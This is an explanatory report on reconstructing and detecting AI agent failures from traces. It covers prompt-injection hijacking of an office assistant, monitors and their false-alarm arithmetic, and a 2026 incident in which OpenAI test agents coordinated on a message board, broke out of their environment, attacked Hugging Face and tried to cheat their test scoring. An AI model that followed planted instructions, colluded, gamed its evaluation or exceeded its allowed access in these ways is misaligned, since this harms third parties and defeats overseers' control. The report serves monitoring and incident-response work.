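Barke and colleagues built a system that checks an agent's run against rules. It first converts logs from different products into a common format, then derives rules from the tools' definitions, the deployer's policies and what has already happened in the run. Each rule has a condition that determines when it applies and a test that the step must pass. For example, if a shop's tool returned a list of T-shirts and the agent said there were 11, the system would apply a rule that checks this number against the list. It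 stores every violation with its evidence, and a judge uses these records to choose the decisive step.

On the retail runs, adding the violations raised the share of steps found from 29.9% to 42.7%. The cheaper version of the system cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for a judge alone. A person took about 20 minutes per run. If the office assistant's deployer had a policy against sending customer files outside the company, a rule for the email tool could flag span G. The check would need a written policy and the recipient's address, which many traces lack.

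A violation can also be real without being the cause of the failure. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned the rest of its work around having the file. Much later, a safety policy blocked one of its requests. The judge chose the block as the cause, rather than the wrong assumption, because the block had produced a clear violation.

Deng and colleagues try to avoid this by reconstructing how each step used earlier ones. In one example, one agent retrieved a table of films and another left a film out when comparing two lists, so the final answer was five instead of six. The reconstructed links led from the answer back to the faulty comparison. In the office assistant's trace, a judge would have to infer the link between the supplier's email and the decision to open the file.

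### Replaying a run with one step changed

Finding a mistake in a trace doesn't prove that it caused the failure. When *VERSE* injected faults into successful runs, only 35.7% of the faults made the run fail. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure 99.2% of the time, but cutting some of the context caused it only 0.4% of the time. A judge that found the missing context might convincingly blame it for a failure that had another cause.

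Replay tests the explanation directly. An investigator restores the system to its state just before the suspect step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. For the office assistant, the investigator would remove the hidden text from the supplier's email and run the assistant from span D.

One rerun isn't enough, because models can respond differently to the same input. If the assistant sent the file in 12 of 20 reruns with the hidden text and in none of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the text caused the leak. If it sent the file equally often in both sets, the investigator would have to look for another cause. Replay can also show that any of several changes would have prevented the leak, such as removing the assistant's access to customer files, so it doesn't settle who was to blame.

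*AgenTracer* (2025) used this approach to label more than 2,000 runs by correcting steps in failed runs and injecting faults into successful ones. Chen and colleagues tested whether replay improves a diagnosis. Their judge chose suspect steps from the trace, then reran the system from those steps. Replay raised the share of exact steps found from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small for a method with a stronger logical basis, perhaps because replay could test only the steps the judge had already chosen, and the team mostly tried changing single steps.

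Chen and colleagues could do this because they stored a runnable copy of each system alongside its traces. Commercial traces rarely come with one. By the time of an investigation, the model provider may have withdrawn the old model, a developer may have changed a tool, and the contents of the mailbox, website or agent's memory may be different. Rerunning the assistant with its real email tool could also send the file again.

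An investigator can avoid some of these problems by feeding the agent the tool results stored in the trace. This works only if the deployer captured the results in full, and only while the agent makes the same tool calls as before. Once the changed step leads to a new call, the trace contains no result for it. The investigator then needs a working copy of the tool or a simulation of it, and the evidence is weaker if the simulation behaves differently from the real tool.

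### What missing fields cost

Few experiments remove fields from traces and measure the effect. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) comes closest to the test that Wang and colleagues proposed in their survey of agent logs, but it used five language models, and no human analysts, to read the traces.

The experiment used 216 generated traces with a fault and 96 without. In each faulty run, one component chose a reference to the wrong record. The reference was valid, so nothing looked unusual until a later step updated the wrong record and a final check failed. Five models, each acting as the judge, had to find the step where the component chose the wrong reference. With the full trace, they found it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model.

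Zhu and Pu then showed the judges only fields that mapped directly onto OpenTelemetry's general format. The judges still detected almost every failure, but they found the step where the failure began in at most 0.5% of cases. In 99% of cases they named the step where the damage appeared. In the office assistant example, a judge making this mistake would blame the email tool at span G and not trace the failure back to the supplier's email.

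In a second test, on 144 of the faulty traces, they removed one kind of information at a time:

| Fields the judge saw | Exact step found, across five models |
| --- | --- |
| All fields | 40.3–100% |
| All except the content of decisions | 0% |
| All except the sources and meanings of references | 9.0–66.0% |
| All except tool inputs, outputs and changes of state | 81.2–100% |
| Only tool activity, checks and final status | 0% |

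The zeros partly reflect the experiment's design. Zhu and Pu built the faulty traces in pairs that became identical once the decisions were removed, so no reader could have told them apart, but a real run might contain other clues. Their OpenTelemetry view also left out decision content that the standard's optional message fields could hold, so it resembles a deployment with content capture off. The good results without tool activity also depend on the design, because the fault lay in a choice that another field recorded. In the office assistant's case, removing tool activity would remove the tool result that contains the supplier's email.

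Tests on ordinary failures show the same pattern, but less strongly. Zhu and Pu gave their models 218 TraceElephant runs. The models identified the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when the runs included the content, and in none when they didn't. When Chen and colleagues removed what each agent had received and kept what it had produced, the share of exact steps found fell from 30% to 19%. Removing only general information about the system, such as its design and the agents' settings, lowered the share to 23%, and removing both the inputs and this information lowered it to 17%.

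Inputs matter because an agent's output shows what it decided but not what it was responding to. Who&When's logs contain only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the benchmark's failures, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from these logs. Some of the judges' errors on it may therefore come from missing evidence.

Judging a run by its final result alone is even less reliable. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the outcome caught 34% of the runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool, while a judge that read the steps caught all of them.

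### Reasoning written at the time and reasoning reconstructed later

If the provider withheld the assistant's reasoning text, an investigator could have another model read the trace and explain why the assistant opened the customer's file. The explanation might read just like the missing text, but it would be a different kind of evidence. The assistant produced its own reasoning before the file left the company, and that reasoning may have influenced its next step. The explanation comes from a model that wasn't involved in the run and may have been given a record of how it ended.

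Wang and colleagues' comparison of loggers counts reasoning as recorded only if the agent exposed it during the run. This is a sensible rule for investigators too. Recorded reasoning can misrepresent why a model acted, but it does show what the model wrote. Reasoning reconstructed afterwards is a hypothesis about the agent, and its agreement with the recorded text wouldn't prove either right.

Several hypotheses may fit the same trace. In EchoLeak, it was unclear whether the assistant had been confused about who wrote the hidden text or had knowingly obeyed an outsider, and the tool calls would be the same in either case. A second model could write a fluent account of whichever explanation it rated more likely.

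Zhu and Pu tested whether models answer "insufficient evidence" when a trace can't establish the cause of a failure. They used pairs of traces that were identical in every visible field but came from failures with different causes, and told the models to give that answer when they couldn't identify one origin. On the more detailed pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single cause every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%.

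Asking the judges to first rule out other causes reduced these figures to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5, but made no difference for the other two judges. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly decline to answer in 34.0% of cases where the evidence was sufficient, up from 24.3%. A confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that the trace contained enough information to support it.

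Investigators can still use reconstructed reasoning to decide what to check. They could test each explanation with a replay, for example by clearly labelling the supplier's email as outside material and seeing whether the assistant still obeys it. They should store the reconstruction separately from the trace, with the name of the model that wrote it, so that nobody later mistakes it for the assistant's own words.

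### Ordinary failures and attacks

In most of the test runs, an agent answered a question wrongly, failed to fix a bug or mishandled an order. None of the five benchmarks in the table focuses on attacks, concealment or harm to third parties, so their scores may not apply to the office assistant's leak.

Barke and colleagues list nine types of error, such as misreading a tool's output or departing from the plan, but none for obeying an attacker's instructions. TRAIL comes closer with a category for misunderstood tasks, since a model can misunderstand its task when it confuses instructions with data. An attack may also have causes that the agent's trace doesn't contain, such as a decision months earlier to give an email assistant access to every customer file.

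An attacker could try to mislead the judge as well. The supplier's email is part of the trace, so its author could add a line telling any model that reviews the run to blame the mail server. An agent hiding its behaviour could write false reasoning for the same purpose. It is easier to find an honest mistake in a record than a cause that somebody has tried to disguise.

The benchmarks also treat each run separately, so they don't test whether a judge could trace a delayed attack back to the earlier run that planted the instruction.

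Finally, the judges are usually told that the run failed, and some also receive the correct answer. Without that answer, the share of failures traced to the exact step in Chen and colleagues' test fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. In the office assistant example, the employee had no reason to think anything had failed.

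## Detecting misuse and misbehaviour from agent records

If nobody has complained, anyone looking for the office assistant's leak has to find one trace among hundreds of similar ones. Which records would help depends on who is doing wrong.

### Whose records would show the harm

The leak is a hijacking, in which an outsider's text redirected an agent that its user and deployer both meant to use properly. The deployer is well placed to detect this if it captures content, because the supplier's email at span C and the tool arguments at span G show that the assistant followed an outsider's instructions. The model provider also receives most of this text in the model calls.

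A user can misuse an agent that works as intended. Suppose an employee who is about to join a competitor asks the agent for ten customer files a day, each time with a plausible reason. The agent does what the employee asked, so comparing the requests with its actions doesn't reveal the misuse. The pattern appears only when someone groups the traces by employee, and many traces don't identify the employee. The document store's access log might identify the employee if the agent used the employee's account.

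The deployer itself may be the wrongdoer. A company that sells fake investments could use agents to write to its victims, and keep excellent traces of the agents' activity to improve its sales. But the company decides what to capture, how long to keep it and who receives the alerts. It could delete the traces before an investigator arrived, or never collect them. Tamper-evident storage wouldn't help much, since an outsider would first have to know there was something to look for. The evidence has to come from parties the company doesn't control, such as the model provider, the email service, the banks and the victims.

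Of these, the model provider has the widest view. It serves many customers, so it might notice the same fraudulent script in twenty accounts. But it sees few of the effects. When the model calls a tool to send an email, the provider learns only what the deployer's software reports back, and can't check whether the message arrived or whether anyone paid. The provider might also receive nearly identical requests from a criminal and from a security firm that tests its clients' staff with fake scam emails. If the deployer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no provider sees the requests at all.

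Lastly, an agent can act against its instructions even when no outsider or dishonest user is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did so. To detect this, a monitor needs the staff's instruction as well as the record of the post. The agent's closing report is a poor substitute for either because such reports often leave things out.

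### Rules, evaluators, alerts and blocks

A rule checks the fields of a trace. For example, the office assistant's deployer could flag every run in which the assistant opens a customer's file and later emails an outside address. Such a rule takes little compute to run on every trace and always gives the same result for the same trace. However, it works only if the tool arguments were recorded, and it catches only behaviour that somebody anticipated.

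Automatic evaluators can catch some of the rest. An evaluator is usually a second model that receives the trace and a question, such as whether the assistant did anything the employee hadn't asked for, and returns a score or a label. Each evaluation costs money, so teams often run evaluators on only a sample of runs. An evaluator that reads 10% of runs and detects 99% of the harmful ones it reads has a 9.9% chance (10% × 99%) of catching any particular harmful run. Reading twice as many traces would double that chance, while even a perfect evaluator would raise it only to 10%.

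What evaluators are asked to check also matters. Many teams use them to check quality, such as whether a reply is clear, polite and relevant. The assistant's reply to the employee would probably do well on all three.

A product can send an alert when a trace matches a rule, a score falls below a threshold or a total looks unusual. Alerts on totals are useful for detecting bulk misuse. If an assistant normally opens 300 files a day and one day opens 3,000, someone should investigate, but a single leaked file would barely change the total.

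A monitor that reads finished traces would find the office assistant's leak too late to prevent it, but it could still help the deployer warn the customer, block the sender and find other runs that read the same email.

OpenAI's GitHub case shows that even a short delay can matter. The company quickly closed the model's public post, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

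To prevent harm, a check has to run after the model requests an action and before the tool starts. The agent's software or a tool gateway holds the action while a rule, a model or a person allows or refuses it. The decision is based on an unfinished run, and a false block is more disruptive than a false alert because it interrupts somebody's work instead of wasting a reviewer's time. Blocking checks can also leave useful records. The test agents in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) sent their traces to Langfuse, where each decision by a guardrail (a check of this kind) had its own span, so a reviewer could tell whether the guardrail had approved an action or had never run.

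Research methods also differ in when they can detect abnormal behaviour. Wang and colleagues compare nine methods that use agent logs, and only four can produce a result while the agent is still working.

### Ten harmful runs in a million

Suppose a deployer's agents complete a million runs, ten of which are harmful. The deployer buys a detector that catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

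```
Real alerts:    10 × 0.99        =  9.9
False alerts:   999,990 × 0.01   ≈  10,000
Share real:     9.9 / 10,010     ≈  0.1%
```

The detector raises about 10,000 alerts, of which about ten are real. In the tests by Barke and colleagues, a person took about 20 minutes to diagnose one failed run. At that speed, one person would need more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two working years, to review all the alerts.

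Catching every harmful run would add only a tenth of a real alert here, on average, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless runs.

Adding a second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it had the same error rates, its errors were independent of the first's, and it checked only the 10,010 flagged runs. It would leave about 100 false alerts and still catch, on average, 9.8 of the ten harmful runs. One person could read the remaining runs in a week. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. An employee who legitimately emails customer files to an outside lawyer might set off both detectors every time.

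The rate of harmful runs is uncertain and must vary a good deal between deployments. An assistant that reads mail from strangers will face more attacks than one that reads only internal reports. A deployer can't find its own rate by counting past attacks, because the count would omit undetected ones.

### Experiments on detecting attacks from traces

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share to see how the detector would perform when attacks are rarer.

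For its own tests, the team trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs involving email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. One detector used only the number of calls to each tool and ten general features, such as the length of the run and the size of the tool results. It used no text, so a deployer could compute most of its inputs from a trace without content capture. It rated a random attacked run as more suspicious than a random harmless one 87.9% of the time.

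When the team set the alarm threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and assumed that 2% of runs were attacked, only 7.6% of the alerts were real. Changing the share of harmless runs that resembled attacks moved this figure between 3.9% and 11.7%.

The ranking of the detectors also reversed as the share of tool calls that involved familiar tools fell below about half, so a deployer that had chosen the best detector on its old tools might have ended up with one of the worst. Hiding some of the tool information during training largely prevented this. On AgentDojo, a separate collection of recorded agent runs, no detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance, although one scored 0.996 when the team trained it on AgentDojo itself. A deployer therefore shouldn't expect a vendor's trained detector to work on its own agents until it has tested the detector on them.

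A language model that hadn't been trained on either benchmark transferred much better. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set, and it reached 0.930 on AgentDojo. With an openly available model, though, only 9.6% of its alerts would be real at a 2% attack rate. AlignmentCheck uses the names and arguments of tool calls but not their results. In the office assistant's case, its input would include the file and the recipient, if the deployer had captured them, but not the supplier's hidden text.

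One weakness of the AgentDojo results is that a single 2024 version of GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the hijacked runs. The attackers in these tests also did not try to adapt to the detectors.

Earlier detectors built on OpenTelemetry traces gave mixed results. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes one that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. Another detected up to 98% of silent failures using 16 features of each trace.

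The more promising approach is to use rules that need little compute to choose which actions a model should examine. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) built such a system in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. Its rules check the pending action and what came before it. For example, a rule might match when an agent has read sensitive data and is about to send something out. A language model then reads the recent trace and the task description, and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones count as a detection. The system is meant to run before the agent acts, and can block the action.

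The team replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which some requests are malicious and some simulated colleagues press the agent to do something unsafe. The test set contained 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones:

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
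| Initial rules choose actions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Refined rules choose actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The model that checks the actions had also refined the rules and its own prompt over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. The refined version would use about 15 billion tokens for a million runs, instead of 48 billion. False alarms also halved, but only from eight safe runs to four. On a separate set of safe runs, the refined version flagged 8 of 33 (24.2%), so its true false alarm rate could be much higher than 5.9%.

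Some of the misses occurred because the records lacked detail. In two unsafe runs, the agent clicked a button in a web browser, and the trace held the number of the page element but not the text on the button. That was too little information for the rules to match the action, so they missed it. Other misses involved actions that no rule covered, such as a software upgrade.

Zhang, Yang and Xu used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check traces, but Anthropic's safeguards sometimes refused the request, mostly when the trace was malicious. The team counted each refusal as a detection. A deployer whose evaluator skipped the refused traces would miss some of the malicious ones.

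With the arithmetic of rare attacks applied to these results, the number of false alerts for each real one looks like this, assuming each method's error rates stay the same:

| Detector | If 2% of runs are harmful | If ten in a million are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented detector, 99% detection and 1% false alarms | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Zhang, Yang and Xu, refined rules and model | 4 | 8,100 |
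| Zhang, Yang and Xu, model checks every action | 7 | 14,500 |
| Abbasi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck with an open model | 9 | 19,000 |
| Abbasi and colleagues, tool counts and general features | 12 | 25,000 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because benchmarks contain many safe runs designed to look tempting or suspicious, and a real office has more routine ones. Even so, the false-alarm rates would have to fall at least a thousandfold before a small team could read every alert.

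### AgentSight and delayed actions

AgentSight joins an agent's model traffic to operating system events, which can give a detector some information missing from the agent's own trace. It tracks only the agent and its descendant processes. When it links an event to a model's reply by timing, it uses a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

Besides the hidden-prompt attack, Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on two ordinary faults. In one, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and the second model that reads AgentSight's events correctly identified the loop. In the other, six coding agents delayed one another by locking files the others needed. The team chose these cases too, so the results give no detection rate to compare with the figures above. The second model runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down, so it is better suited to finding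 harm afterwards than to stopping it.

AgentSight's half-second window is a problem when an action is delayed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hijacked agent that sets up a scheduled task, which the operating system runs an hour later. AgentSight can't connect the task to the agent, because the agent didn't start it directly and the window has passed. LangSmith and Langfuse would record the agent's request to create the task, but not what the task did.

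AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model, and the label stays on any file the agent then writes. If another program later opens or runs that file, it picks up the label. In one test, this linked the scheduled task's network connection to the exchange that had created the task. In another, it linked a harmful command to an instruction file that an earlier session had altered. This is close to the case of the assistant that saves a malicious note on Monday and acts on it on Thursday, if the note is in a file on a machine the deployer monitors.

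The labels slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8.0%. They can also spread too far, since a file that many programs read could link unrelated actions. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the links are wrong or missing.

### Reasoning text compared with actions

Actions alone can be hard to judge. Sending a file to a supplier is ordinary, so a monitor given only span G would need to know whether this supplier should have the file. If the assistant had written that it was sending the file because of an instruction in the email, the action would be much easier to judge.

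Experiments suggest that access to an agent's reasoning text helps monitors detect misbehaviour, but that the size of the advantage depends on the task. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) found that, in ordinary conditions, reasoning text substantially improved detection on two benchmarks. A monitor that read only actions performed close to chance on one benchmark and was moderately accurate on the other, where the agent's commands exposed the risk. Command records may therefore be more useful for monitoring a coding agent than a list of emails is for monitoring an office assistant.

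The reply a user reads is a poor substitute for reasoning text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open models questions with misleading hints and compared their reasoning with their visible answers. When the reasoning acknowledged that a hint had influenced the model, a monitor that read only the answer missed this in 55.4% of cases. It missed more than 90% for two models, though cut-off outputs partly explain the figure for one of them. Answers mentioned a hint that the reasoning didn't mention only 0.5% of the time.

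In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the reply acknowledged the hint. These experiments used questions and hints, not agents with tools, so the percentages may not apply to an agent that reads email. The results do support flagging runs where the reasoning and the reply disagree about what happened, but a customer can do this only if the provider returns the reasoning in readable form.

### What model providers monitor and what customers can buy

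Model providers can examine more of a model's internal workings than their customers can. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring for the company's internal use of its models, followed by human response. The first layer uses activation probes, which read the numerical signals inside the model as it works. The next three are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, in that order. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The base-rate arithmetic is a good argument for layered monitoring of this kind, in which later layers can spend more effort on fewer cases.

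Probes might catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from a company that studies the internals of models, reports a clear internal signal when a model earns its reward by cheating, and describes probes that detect it in real time. A deployer that runs an open model itself could build such probes, but customers of a hosted model can't, because the signals stay on the provider's servers.

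OpenAI changed how it monitors its long-running model after seeing that a series of acceptable steps could add up to something nobody would have approved. The new monitor reads the whole run as it develops, and it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. A customer might take one of the missed cases more seriously, because the model explored other machines under its user's name, and tried to reach some belonging to other employees, without a good reason.

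OpenAI published no false-alarm rate with this test, but it says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that the company has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers have also found gaps in the company's internal monitoring.

Monitoring customers' use is a different problem from monitoring internal use, because the provider doesn't know what each customer has authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats protection against misuse and misalignment in external use as a separate stage. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes finding unknown faults by having reasoning models read real conversations and infer from users' responses when a model has done something wrong. This could find a fault that annoys thousands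 of people, but it would miss the office assistant's fault because its user was satisfied.

A deployer can buy or build several of the same parts as the provider: rules that check every run, a model that reviews suspicious runs, a gateway that can hold an action, and a monitor on the operating system. It also knows things the provider doesn't, such as which addresses belong to real suppliers, which employee made the request, and whether policy allows customer files to leave the company. A deployer that captures tool arguments and user identities may well have better evidence of hijacking and of misuse by its own staff than the provider does.

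The deployer and the provider can also respond in different ways. The deployer can cancel the assistant's access to the mailbox, contact the customer and question the employee. The provider can restrict an account, retrain the model or change its safeguards for everyone. Anthropic can also restrict a single end customer if the deployer has identified that customer in its requests. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out in September 2026 how the company investigates and discloses misbehaviour, and came with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A deployer could use such reports to write rules for faults that its own agents haven't yet shown.

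Buying more monitoring does little about a dishonest deployer, because the deployer chooses what to buy. The provider can cut off the deployer if it recognises the misuse from the text of the requests, but it would have to judge without seeing most of the harm.

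## What real investigations could and could not reconstruct

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Both companies have since published accounts based on their records, and three outside researchers have examined part of OpenAI's. The case involved a laboratory's internal systems, so it applies to commercial tracing products only by analogy. But much like someone tracing the office assistant's leak, the investigators had to work back from the damage to the agents, and then to what had prompted them.

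The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the timeline

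Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Hugging Face's security software uses a language model to sort alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 logged events to work out what had happened.

The most useful logs came from an outside sandbox (an isolated machine for running code) that belonged to neither company and that the agents had used as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while shutting them out. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it matched the log entries to commands and attempted test answers, then compared them with its own platform's logs. Hugging Face could see what the agents had tried from the sandbox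 logs and used the platform logs to help determine what had worked. AgentSight combines two views of an agent in a similar way, but while the agent is running.

The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up the daily totals to 17,613 and notes that the agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so an investigator reading the list had to pick out the few that succeeded.

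Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials left the company. A deployer that plans to use a hosted model to read its traces after an attack could run into the same refusals, so it should test for this in advance.

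### What the target's records could not show

On 16 July, Hugging Face described its material as the attacker's full action log. According to the later summary that Schneier quotes, however, Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs on the sandbox, so the figure of 17,600 actions is a minimum. Hugging Face deciphered most, but not all, of what the agents had encrypted.

At the time of the 16 July disclosure, investigators could not identify the model behind the attack, or even determine whether it was hosted or downloaded by the attacker. The later summary refers throughout to a single agent, although OpenAI's records show that hundreds took part. Their actions had passed through the same outside sandbox, which probably made the agents hard to tell apart.

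Hugging Face also had to infer the agents' motive. It believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. That was a reasonable reading of the agents' actions, but their own words later suggested a different motive.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly asked OpenAI to "release the traces from the 'rogue' agents" so that researchers could study them (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) explains that a victim needs such traces because it sees only what its own systems recorded, and may have to replace credentials or rebuild machines before it knows how far the agent got.

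OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that it contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, so that account doesn't come only from the target. Publishing full traces would carry risks, because they contain working credentials and descriptions of weaknesses. Ticong suggests removing both, which would still leave researchers with the order of events and the agents' changes of plan.

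### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's own records held signs of trouble more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had begun leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date | What the records showed | Who saw it | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
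| 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team, at about this time | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call security staff | They advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Incident responders, after an outage | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
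| 9–13 July | Agents discussing and carrying out the intrusion | Nobody at OpenAI | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of accounts linked to the shared service | Security staff, after an alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere | Responders at OpenAI, then Hugging Face | The companies found that they were investigating the same agents |

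Staff had seen the messages in May, and on 27 June they worked out that agents in a test were using the shared service to communicate and to reach other systems, so a lack of records wasn't the problem up to 5 July. After the outage, OpenAI fixed the weakness the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how important the messages were. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

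The decision of 27 June may have seemed more reasonable then than it does now. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so an alert about suspicious network activity during a test might have seemed like a sign that the test was working. A security team at an ordinary company would have less reason to expect an office assistant to probe its network.

The delay from 9 to 13 July had a different cause. Transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions existed, but OpenAI had mostly monitored reasoning text from internal coding, not from research runs like these. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and the estimate covers only one known incident, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise.

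Some records were probably missing too. OpenAI plans to add more sensors on individual machines and use the same basic monitoring across all its research systems, which suggests its coverage had been patchy. But poor visibility of agents' actions explains little about the weeks before the attack, because OpenAI's staff had already seen the agents' behaviour. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* nevertheless presents poor visibility as perhaps the main lesson of the case. Delangue's criticism fits the evidence better. According to Fortune (2026), he said that companies such as OpenAI could analyse their agents' logs and traces, and called this "101 of agent monitoring".

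### How two companies matched their records

The alert on 19 July came six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended, when agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure in a separate incident. In one of that day's runs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported, another internal model used material that the earlier agents had left behind. If the attack on its own infrastructure hadn't set off an alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

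OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, not yet knowing that its own agents were behind the attack. It found out on 20 July, when its responders discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the case.

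Two more matches followed, as Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's shared service and the same outside account. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face first noticed that address, so it's unclear whether Hugging Face could have made the link sooner. Neither company could have confirmed the link from its own records alone.

Unlike the delays before the attack, this one came from missing information. Each company had half of the information, and no identifier connected the halves. An agent identifier of the kind oversight researchers propose might have helped if a system outside the agents' control had attached it to every outgoing request. Agents that were already getting around controls might have removed an identifier they added themselves.

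OpenAI's records also show earlier contact with Hugging Face that the July timeline doesn't cover. On 13 and 26 May, agents used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally made public. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

### Six days on site

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine its transcripts. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

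The researchers worked from two sets of records. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other held about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' original reasoning. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

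The investigators established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could trace how one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others, and how some agents handed out work. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test.

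The agents' reasoning also changed the likely explanation of the attack. Many agents had concluded, often correctly, that their own task was impossible. They believed that a program would read their transcripts and fail them if they had cheated, so they wanted to find out how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues think this was a stronger motive than stealing solutions. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and a record of actions alone could hardly have revealed that the agents were trying to fool one.

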